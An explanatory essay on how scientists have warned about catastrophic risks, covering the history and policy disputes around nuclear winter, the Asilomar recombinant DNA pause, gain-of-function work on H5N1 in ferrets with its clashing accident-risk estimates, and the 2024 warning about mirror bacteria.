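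*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) divides the process into steps. Heat from the explosions sets a city alight, the fires turn part of the fuel into soot, and hot air carries the soot upwards. Rain soon washes out whatever stays in the lower atmosphere. But it hardly ever rains in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which makes the soot rise further.

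A rough calculation shows how the uncertainties multiply. Several studies assume that each Hiroshima-sized bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, so a hundred would burn 1,300. If each square kilometre holds 200,000 tonnes of fuel, 2 percent of the fuel becomes soot and 80 percent of the soot reaches the stratosphere, about 4 million tonnes of soot would end up there. Halving the fuel per square kilometre and both percentages would reduce the total to an eighth, or about half a million tonnes.

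The effect of a given amount of soot is easier to estimate. If it spreads evenly around the world, the share of overhead sunlight that gets through is

e^(−kM/A)

where M is the mass of soot in grams, A is the Earth's surface area in square metres and k is the area of light that a gram of soot can absorb, typically about 7 square metres. The table compares this formula with the average cooling that climate models produced in 2007.

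| Soot in the stratosphere | Sunlight blocked, by the formula | Global cooling in the 2007 models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 7% | 1.25°C |
| 50 million tonnes | 50% | about 3.5°C |
| 150 million tonnes | 87% | 7 to 8°C |

The oceans store so much heat that they would limit the cooling from the loss of light. Land far from the sea would cool much more than average.

TTAPS used a simpler model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land and ignored winds and seasons. In its main case, a 5,000-megaton war, the land cooled to about minus 20°C within a month or so. Another case used only 100 megatons, but Martin points out that it involved 1,000 bombs, all aimed at cities of a suitable size. Many readers took this case to mean that a hundred bombs could cause a nuclear winter. A companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and others raised the possibility of human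 extinction only in its summary and conclusion. Martin offers Tasmania as a counterexample because it has a mild oceanic climate, hydroelectric power and enough sheep to feed its people through a failed harvest.

Martin thought that supporters of the theory wanted to show that the worst case was possible, while critics asked for the most likely outcome and expected the supporters to prove it. This was a disagreement about inductive risk, and it was harder to resolve because TTAPS had no way to calculate how likely the worst case was.

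### Sagan's campaign

Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, was already famous for his television series *Cosmos*. He announced the findings on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million, nearly two months before the *Science* paper appeared. A two-day conference in Washington opened the next day. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account, the organisers had hired a public relations agency as early as April.

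About a hundred scientists had reviewed the team's work at a private meeting that April, and comments on the draft led the team to correct a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke. Three of the five team members worked for NASA, and the team also had reason to doubt that quieter methods would work. One scientist told Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019), for *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, that a NASA official had telephoned him the night before a 1982 conference and told him not to present his results, for fear of angering the Reagan administration.

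Sagan admitted that the calculations might contain a serious mistake, and said that nobody could test them by experiment, "or at least, not more than once" (quoted in WNYC's *How the Threat of Nuclear Winter Changed the Cold War*). He still used them to argue in *Foreign Affairs* that the world should cut its arsenals below the threshold for nuclear winter, which he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The superpowers had tens of thousands. Later researchers doubted that there was a sharp threshold, and the formula above has none, since each extra tonne of soot blocks a little more light.

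Officials took the science seriously but rejected the policy. In 1985 the Defense Department told Congress that the possible effects on climate only strengthened the case for preventing war through deterrence. Reagan cited the same effects to justify his planned missile defences, and the Soviet government used them to press for arms control on its own terms. Edward Teller, who had once worried about igniting the atmosphere, called Sagan a propagandist and said the uncertainties were too large for any firm conclusion. Yet in 1983 an internal study at Livermore, the weapons laboratory Teller had helped to found, had made predictions similar to those of TTAPS. It found that a full-scale war could cool continents by up to 30°C (Portside, 2024, reprinted from the National Security Archive).

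### "Nuclear autumn" and the Kuwait fires

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model with winds, oceans and seasons. In the model, warm air from the sea kept the continents from freezing so deeply, and rain removed some of the smoke. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the most apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They expected average summer temperatures on northern land to fall by about 12°C, and commentators called this "nuclear autumn".

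The milder name misled people, because a drop of 12°C in July would destroy most northern crops. Thompson and Schneider themselves denied having refuted the basic idea. In *Nuclear Winter*, a 1989 letter to *The Scientist*, Malone complained that journalists still treated the question as open when an international study by 300 scientists had resolved it in 1985. That study had found less extreme cooling than TTAPS had, but concluded that hunger could endanger more people than the explosions. It settled whether smoke in the stratosphere would harm agriculture, but not how much smoke would get there.

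In January 1991 Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt harvests in South Asia. He debated the physicist Fred Singer on television, who expected rain to clear the smoke within days. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight. It was dark at noon and several degrees colder beneath the smoke, but most of the smoke stayed below 6 kilometres and did not disrupt Asian harvests. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

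The failure showed that he had been too confident about how high smoke would rise. It was weaker evidence against nuclear winter itself, because scattered wells burn differently from a whole city. Smoke from the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020 later climbed much higher. Between 0.4 and 0.9 million tonnes of it reached the stratosphere, where the Sun's heat lifted part of it to 35 kilometres. Instruments could still detect it 15 months later.

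Many people, though, associated the theory with Sagan, and his mistake counted against it. In 1992 members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against electing him, which colleagues attributed largely to resentment of his fame. How much nuclear winter contributed is unclear, since Harvard had already refused him tenure in 1968. The Academy gave him a medal for public service in 1994. Younger scientists had more to lose. Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed seven people involved with the subject and heard that it would have been "suicidal" for a junior researcher to speak out on nuclear policy.

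### Newer models and the 2025 review

Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped after the Cold War. In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and others revived it by using modern climate models to simulate a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan exploded a hundred Hiroshima-size bombs. They estimated that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, cool the world by 1.25°C for several years and reduce rainfall by 10 percent.

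In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied the same war and found no nuclear winter. They used the same climate model as a 2014 study that had predicted up to 1.6°C of cooling, but they also simulated the fires. In their simulation, about 0.2 million of 3.7 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. Robock and Toon replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a crowded Indian or Pakistani city, which would contain more fuel. In 2020 a team at Livermore found that smoke would rise higher than Los Alamos had calculated, but that the cooling would end sooner than in the 2014 study.

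Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists have generally divided by employer, with university researchers finding severe effects and weapons laboratories playing them down. The Los Alamos result fits this pattern, but the two Livermore studies do not fit it well. Ross also complains that the laboratories do not collaborate with university researchers. This point is more useful, because the two groups could agree on what a typical city contains before they simulate the fires.

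*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) describes a war between the United States and Russia that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, after which about 6 billion people would starve. This estimate assumes that international trade stops and that each country feeds as many people as it can and leaves the rest with nothing. It does not count the loss of fertiliser, fuel and transport, which would make the famine worse. But the estimate depends above all on the amount of soot, and critics dispute how much would rise.

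The National Academies published the independent review Congress had asked for as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own but proposed four scenarios for others to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands. It also thought countries would be more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond. It mainly recommended that different groups run the same cases through different models, as climate scientists do for their assessments.

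Robock and colleagues took the review as confirmation that smoke in the stratosphere would cause a nuclear winter. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* emphasised the review's advice to pay less attention to extreme cases. Both readings are fair, because the committee accepted that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world but did not settle how much would reach it.

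### Why only one warning became routine

Part of the difference is in the evidence. Astronomers can predict where an asteroid will be next month and then check, so they can test their methods thousands of times without an impact. Scientists can't test the whole sequence from a nuclear war to a failed harvest, but they can test many of its steps, for instance by surveying what cities contain, measuring the soot from burning building materials and tracking smoke from wildfires. Forty years after TTAPS, the committee found that researchers still knew less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests.

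Robock and colleagues report that no funding for such work is available from key US agencies. They add that some strategists think too much attention to the effects of nuclear weapons could weaken deterrence, by suggesting that the United States would not dare to use them. The asteroid warning threatened nobody's budget or strategy, and it meant new work for weapons designers. In 1992 Teller and others met at Los Alamos to discuss deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives. Sagan again opposed Teller, warning that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

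The remedies differed even more. One country can search the sky by itself, and most of the benefit comes from learning that no large asteroid is about to hit Earth. Nuclear disarmament requires rivals to agree, and Scouras and colleagues fear that deep cuts could make war more likely. Suppose that a war with today's arsenals would kill 2 billion people, that one with much smaller arsenals would kill 500 million, and that the yearly chance of war is now 0.1 percent. The cuts would save lives on average unless they raised that chance above 0.4 percent. Better climate models can improve the estimates of deaths, but they can't show how disarmament would change the chance of war.

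Storing food and planning how to share it are cheaper precautions. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026), the food researcher Florian Ulrich Jehn argues that countries without nuclear weapons should prepare, since they have no say in whether anyone uses them. These measures would also help after a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, so a government can justify them without settling the argument about soot.

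Publicity at first helped the theory of nuclear winter get attention. Within two years of the *Parade* article, Congress had held several hearings and ordered the Pentagon to report on the theory. But Crutzen and Birks's paper had already led to a hearing in September 1982 without a publicity campaign. Scouras and colleagues attribute the later loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War. By their own count, however, new publications had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, when the superpowers still had most of their weapons. Scouras and colleagues also found no definitive evidence that the theory had led to arms cuts, although Mikhail Gorbachev said it had influenced him.

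Asteroid astronomers have also had plenty of publicity, including a false alarm and two Hollywood films in 1998. They could recover from an embarrassing forecast because anyone could check the next one. Sagan announced a frightening result and a disputed policy together, before most scientists could read the paper, which made it easy for opponents of the policy to attack the science. He could have published the paper first and written for *Parade* two months later without weakening the warning much, since the arsenals were not going to change in the meantime.

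## Recombinant DNA and laboratory-modified bird flu

The scientists who warned of nuclear winter could call for disarmament without giving up any of their own research. Molecular biologists had more to lose when they began to worry about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 they paused some of their experiments, and a year later most of the field's leaders agreed on safety rules. Flu researchers faced a similar decision in 2011, after two laboratories altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. They paused too, but scientists have argued about such experiments ever since.

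### A pause on their own experiments

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, and Pollack feared it might cause cancer in people. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the worry at first, but abandoned the experiment a few months later after talking to colleagues.

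SV40 had already contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that several million people had received the vaccine with no apparent change in their cancer rates. Even so, Berg organised a conference on tumour viruses in January 1973. Francis Black of Yale suggested there that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the research helped to control cancer. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, answered that those who died might easily be people who had no part in the research and would get none of the fame.

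By that summer Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a much easier way to combine DNA. When Boyer described it at a conference in New Hampshire, someone exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA." On the last morning, the remaining participants spent about half an hour on the matter and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy asked Berg to do this.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, whose technique had prompted the concern. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to one in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing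 atomic data that might help Germany. Many biologists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause.

### Four days at Asilomar

The pause was to last until an international meeting could decide what to do next. About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and Berg had chosen them. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers there, recalled in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that scientists queued at the payphone to tell colleagues about the advances they had just learned of.

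They disagreed about almost everything else. One working group proposed detailed controls on experiments with bacteria. Ephraim Anderson, a British epidemiologist, asked its members to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Watson had signed the letter calling for the pause but now wanted to end it without strict categories of risk. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

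Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment as a way to let most of the work resume. Laboratories normally rely on physical containment, such as filters and sealed cabinets, to keep microbes in. Brenner wanted them to also use microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some participants stayed up that night designing such a microbe.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen if somebody fell ill, including negligence suits and the Secretary of Labor having the final say over experiments. Fredrickson thinks this talk made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The organisers spent the night writing a draft. Just before lunch the next day, Berg asked for a show of hands, and only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against it.

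*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from microbes that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
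| Low | Combining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that produces spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, bacteria tested for their inability to spread |

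The participants also agreed to put off some experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, because no existing laboratory could contain them safely enough. They expected the rules to start strict and to change as people learned more.

### How the rules loosened

The day after the meeting, a new committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed in June 1976 and, for some experiments, required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive if it spilled. A ten-litre spill would leave about 100,000 survivors, which helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar had put off larger batches that might make harmful products.

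The guidelines were not law, but a laboratory that broke them could lose its NIH money. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research it also paid for. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council held heated hearings and set up its own committee to review experiments at local universities. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and none passed. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time and later wrote the history cited above, preferred guidelines partly because they were easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

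The NIH often revised its guidelines for recombinant DNA research. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the changes. The agency eased the rules at the end of 1978 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted experiments with the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 percent of studies used. David Baltimore, who helped organise the Asilomar conference, had by then proposed making the system voluntary. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep it compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

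The NIH relaxed the rules because nobody had been harmed and because scientists had better evidence about the bacteria. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists concluded that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to become one that could cause an epidemic. After 1981, most of the work went on with few special controls and still produced no epidemic. The clean record under the earlier, strict rules proves little by comparison, since those rules might have prevented an accident.

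Berg said in 2007 that the group had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be cautious. According to AI Impacts, he went further in 2015, saying that the members of his committee had privately believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero. If so, they thought even a small chance of disaster justified a cheap precaution. Suppose the seven-month delay cost 100 million dollars and would have prevented an epidemic killing a million people. At 10 million dollars per death, the pause was worthwhile if the chance of that epidemic was above one in 100,000.

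### What the organisers left out

At the start of the Asilomar conference, Baltimore said that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that participants were not there to discuss that use. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. Baltimore explained that the organisers left this out because some participants saw it as a question of free inquiry. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to make weapons with the technique. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved. The Soviet government had already signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so a sentence in the conference statement would hardly have stopped the programme.

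The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the organisers had treated recombinant DNA as a technical problem with "a technical fix" and had ignored the purposes of the research, including the possible alteration of humans. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a similar change in the wider American debate. Before Asilomar, people argued about whether to engineer humans, but in the two years afterwards they argued mostly about escaped microbes and who should regulate laboratories.

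Hardly anyone from outside the profession took part in the conference. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. Participants never formally discussed it, and Brenner said that most people "just read and threw away" their copies. Money was also at stake. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly filed for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the filing had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

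The usual defence is that a broader meeting would have agreed on nothing. Many of the original leaders returned to Asilomar 25 years later to discuss this with historians and ethicists. The reunion's organiser writes in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that they concluded the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its agenda was limited to safety.

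The fiftieth anniversary meeting in February 2025 was a rough test of the alternative. About 300 people, including activists, artists and Indigenous representatives, discussed biological weapons, artificial intelligence, the release of modified organisms and the possibility of mirror bacteria. They published 27 statements, called "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. Cobb, who attended, writes that the meeting inevitably fell short of its ambitions. But the comparison with the original meeting isn't entirely fair, because nobody in 2025 was waiting for permission to resume research.

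Other anniversary assessments differed more. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the original process "a remarkable success story" and the fears behind it greatly overstated. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' freedom for a while but eventually made the public distrust them. They are judging different results, and both could be right. A discussion limited to a few topics can also include a wide range of people. When the government added lay members to the NIH committee in 1978, Fredrickson doubted that they would understand the science, but he later decided that they had helped calm the political dispute.

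### Bird flu in ferrets

By early 2012, doctors had confirmed nearly 600 human infections with the bird flu virus H5N1, and about 60 percent of those patients had died. The true death rate was probably lower, since mild cases often go unnoticed. The virus hardly ever spread between people, and some virologists doubted that it could evolve to do so readily.

Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people do. They hoped the results would show health agencies which changes to watch for in wild bird flu viruses. Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and both teams submitted papers to leading journals.

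The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The following month, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. They defended their experiments as important and safe and wanted time to explain the benefits to everyone else, whereas Berg's group had stopped because they weren't sure their experiments were safe.

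Withholding the details was difficult because health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to see them, and nobody had a workable system for deciding who else should. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu researchers and health officials, and the group favoured publishing in full. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

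The board had learned that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died, and had heard more about how the findings could help monitor wild viruses. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had chosen the speakers to get the result they wanted. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as a sensitive export and made him apply for a licence before sending it to *Science*. Both papers came out by the end of June. The review came too late for anyone who thought the experiments too dangerous to do, because the viruses already existed and the board could only advise on the papers.

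### Rival petitions and changing rules

The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, but the argument started again in the summer of 2014, after several accidents at US government laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved a modified virus, but they made it harder to believe that good laboratories don't make mistakes.

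In July a group of scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a halt to the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had weighed the risks and benefits objectively. This Cambridge Working Group suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. Another group, Scientists for Science, soon replied that researchers could do such work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. Its members also doubted that anyone could weigh the benefits accurately, because research often pays off in unexpected ways. Each group collected well over a hundred signatures.

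In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, a broad term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also affected some work that few people had objected to, such as developing mice for testing MERS treatments, and the NIH had to grant exemptions.

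The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a framework for reviewing proposals to create enhanced pandemic pathogens before funding them. The department kept its reviewers' names secret, and in the first four years they examined only three projects. By then the dispute over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory had made gain-of-function research a partisan issue in the United States.

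The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended funding for it elsewhere until officials had written new rules. They had 120 days, but missed the September deadline. In the meantime, the NIH suspended dozens of studies, some on tuberculosis.

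### One in a thousand, or once in 33 billion years

The two sides did not agree, even roughly, on the risk of an accident. US laboratories working with dangerous microbes under high containment had recorded four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or a 0.2 percent chance per laboratory each year. In a 2014 paper in the journal *mBio*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby combined that rate with a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a chance of about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 of causing a pandemic in a given year. They calculated that this was equivalent to an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

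Fouchier replied in the same journal that an accident at his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates of the risk is about three million times higher. Fouchier pointed out that his laboratory took precautions most of the other laboratories in the data had not, such as vaccinating staff against H5N1 and, after an exposure, giving them antiviral drugs and isolating them.

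If six precautions each reduce the risk tenfold and fail independently, together they reduce it a millionfold. But a worker who doesn't notice an exposure will neither take the drugs nor go into isolation, so one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. If there is a one in a thousand chance that Fouchier's precautions do little, and the risk in that case is one in 10,000 a year, that possibility alone makes the overall risk one in 10 million a year, about 3,000 times his figure.

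Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. They based their rate on only four infections, which came from laboratories working with other microbes. They also assumed that a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread between people, but nobody knows whether it would. Their highest death toll depends on a death rate close to that of known human H5N1 cases, although the ferrets that caught the modified virus through the air survived.

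Fouchier put a worker's yearly chance of infection below one in 10 million. Confirming that by the usual 95 percent standard would take about 30 million person-years of laboratory work without an infection, so experience won't confirm his estimate soon. The NIH hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risk. Its report of about a thousand pages mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because the records of laboratory accidents were too poor to support a reliable figure for the overall risk.

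### Why only one group reached agreement

The scientists at Asilomar gave up less than it seems. The pause applied to almost everyone in a new field, so nobody could use it to overtake a rival, and most of their research could continue. Biological containment then gave them a way to resume the paused experiments. A lasting ban on making bird flu more transmissible would have ended a central line of research for a few laboratories, while many of those demanding it were epidemiologists and security experts who would have lost nothing. Virologists also had reason to fear a vague definition, as the trouble over the MERS mice showed.

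Berg's control over the invitations also made agreement easier. Most people at Asilomar would have to follow the rules they were voting on, and the strongest critics of self-regulation were absent. In the bird flu case, a board with many security experts first recommended withholding the details of the experiments, while a meeting dominated by flu researchers recommended publishing them. The 2014 petitions attracted people who had already chosen a side.

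The dispute over recombinant DNA continued after the vote at Asilomar. Fredrickson describes about five years of recriminations, with lawsuits, town meetings and scientists on both sides. The quarrel faded as evidence came in. Researchers could check whether weakened bacteria survived in animals, relax one rule at a time and tighten it again if something went wrong. But nobody can ethically test whether a modified flu virus spreads between people, and a mistake might start a pandemic.

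The best explanation, then, is that the bird flu dispute has lasted so long because the hazard is hard to test. Researchers can still measure one part of the risk, how often laboratory workers become infected. If every high-containment laboratory had to report its accidents and its staff's working hours, both sides could at least start their calculations from the same figure.

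## Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about a bacterium built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They tried to address the danger before anyone could make such a bacterium, whereas the bird flu experiments were reviewed only after the viruses existed. The scientists, several of whom had once hoped to create a mirror bacterium, feared that if one escaped, it could infect people, animals and plants, and that little in nature would keep its numbers down.

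### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, which have the same parts but don't fit the same glove. Chemists call this property chirality, from the Greek word for hand. Louis Pasteur discovered it in 1848 while studying crystals from wine-making. Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism* that Pasteur saw under the microscope that some crystals leaned to the left and others to the right. He separated them and found that they affected light differently. The two forms otherwise behave alike until they interact with another molecule that is itself left- or right-handed. For example, one form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

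Living things nearly always use only one of a molecule's two mirror-image forms. The sugars in DNA are right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed, in both bacteria and people, and nobody knows why. A mirror bacterium would have the same parts as an ordinary one, all reversed. It would behave exactly like the original except when it interacted with ordinary life.

Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which could be useful drugs. The body's enzymes can't easily break them down, so they last longer, and they rarely provoke an immune reaction. These properties do no harm in a drug, but they could be disastrous in a bacterium because it can reproduce.

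### Why nothing might stop it

Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit molecules on the invader. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried about mirror bacteria at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. But other cells have to detect the invader before the body makes antibodies, and Hand realised that their receptors might not fit a mirror bacterium, Ornes (2026) reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

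Inherited immune disorders give some idea of what might follow. James Smith, one of the 38 authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that about 30 percent of patients with one such disorder die before the age of two, even though other parts of their immune system work. Animals and plants also rely on receptors that might not detect mirror bacteria, so a single mirror species might infect many hosts.

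In soil and seawater, viruses called phages kill huge numbers of bacteria. A phage reproduces by getting a bacterium to read its genes, but a mirror bacterium could not read them. Larger predators might swallow mirror bacteria but be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would also have trouble finding food, since much of what ordinary microbes eat would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and the authors think these would be enough for slow growth. A bacterium that divided only once a day would have about a billion descendants after a month if none of them died and the food lasted.

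Some existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria. But people might have to take them every day, because they could keep catching the infection from their surroundings. "You can't bleach the earth," the microbiologist Vaughn Cooper, another of the authors, told Zadeh. Nobody could treat all the wild animals and plants, either.

All of this is inference, and the scientists Zadeh interviewed admitted that they didn't know how an outbreak would unfold. They can test some of it safely, because ordinary bacteria in mirror-image surroundings should fare exactly as mirror bacteria would in ordinary ones. Flu researchers have no such substitute for testing whether a modified virus spreads between people. Smith says that in existing experiments exposing ordinary bacteria to mirror compounds, the compounds poisoned the bacteria only at higher concentrations than they would usually encounter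 in blood or in the environment. But no set of experiments could cover every species of mirror bacterium that someone might make, or every habitat it might reach.

### From a research proposal to a warning

The idea that mirror life would be dangerous dates back to at least 1992. That year, after a team made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out in a letter to *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. They advised anyone planning to make life to consider this in detail first. *Wired* raised a similar concern in 2010. Biologists didn't pursue the concern because mirror organisms seemed far beyond anything they could make.

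In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a pioneer of synthetic cells. He also recalled that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. Later that year the foundation awarded a grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (quoted in Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). The recipients included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota who was later the first author of the warning. Public funders in China and Europe also supported mirror biology.

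Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, had already begun a separate inquiry. Someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 the foundation began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who grew more worried the more he read. In February 2022 Esvelt described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, over dinner near Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't find a mistake, and neither could the immunologists and ecologists he consulted.

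From late 2023, a growing group tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten all life. Adamala joined and gradually changed her mind. She told Ornes she was embarrassed that others had noticed the danger first. Glass heard the argument in early 2024 from Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, and began to feel ill as they went through it. He then co-chaired the working group with Jack Szostak, a Nobel-winning chemist.

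Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, American research agencies, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments. They released a 299-page technical report with the article on 12 December, and the *New York Times* published a story by Zimmer (2024) the same day. The *Technical report on mirror bacteria* explains that staying silent seemed worse than speaking out, because well-meaning researchers would probably end up making mirror bacteria if nobody raised serious concerns. The group asked scientists not to make them unless new evidence showed that they were safe, but wanted work on mirror-molecule drugs and ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

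### Who paid for the warning

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a long-established funder of science, supported work on the technical report. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Many in the movement prioritise preventing human extinction. Open Philanthropy also funds the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that members of the group helped to found and that Smith now runs. Smith had worked on biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, according to *James Smith*, his staff biography from the J. Craig Venter Institute. The institute states in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it and its staff received no funding for the research.

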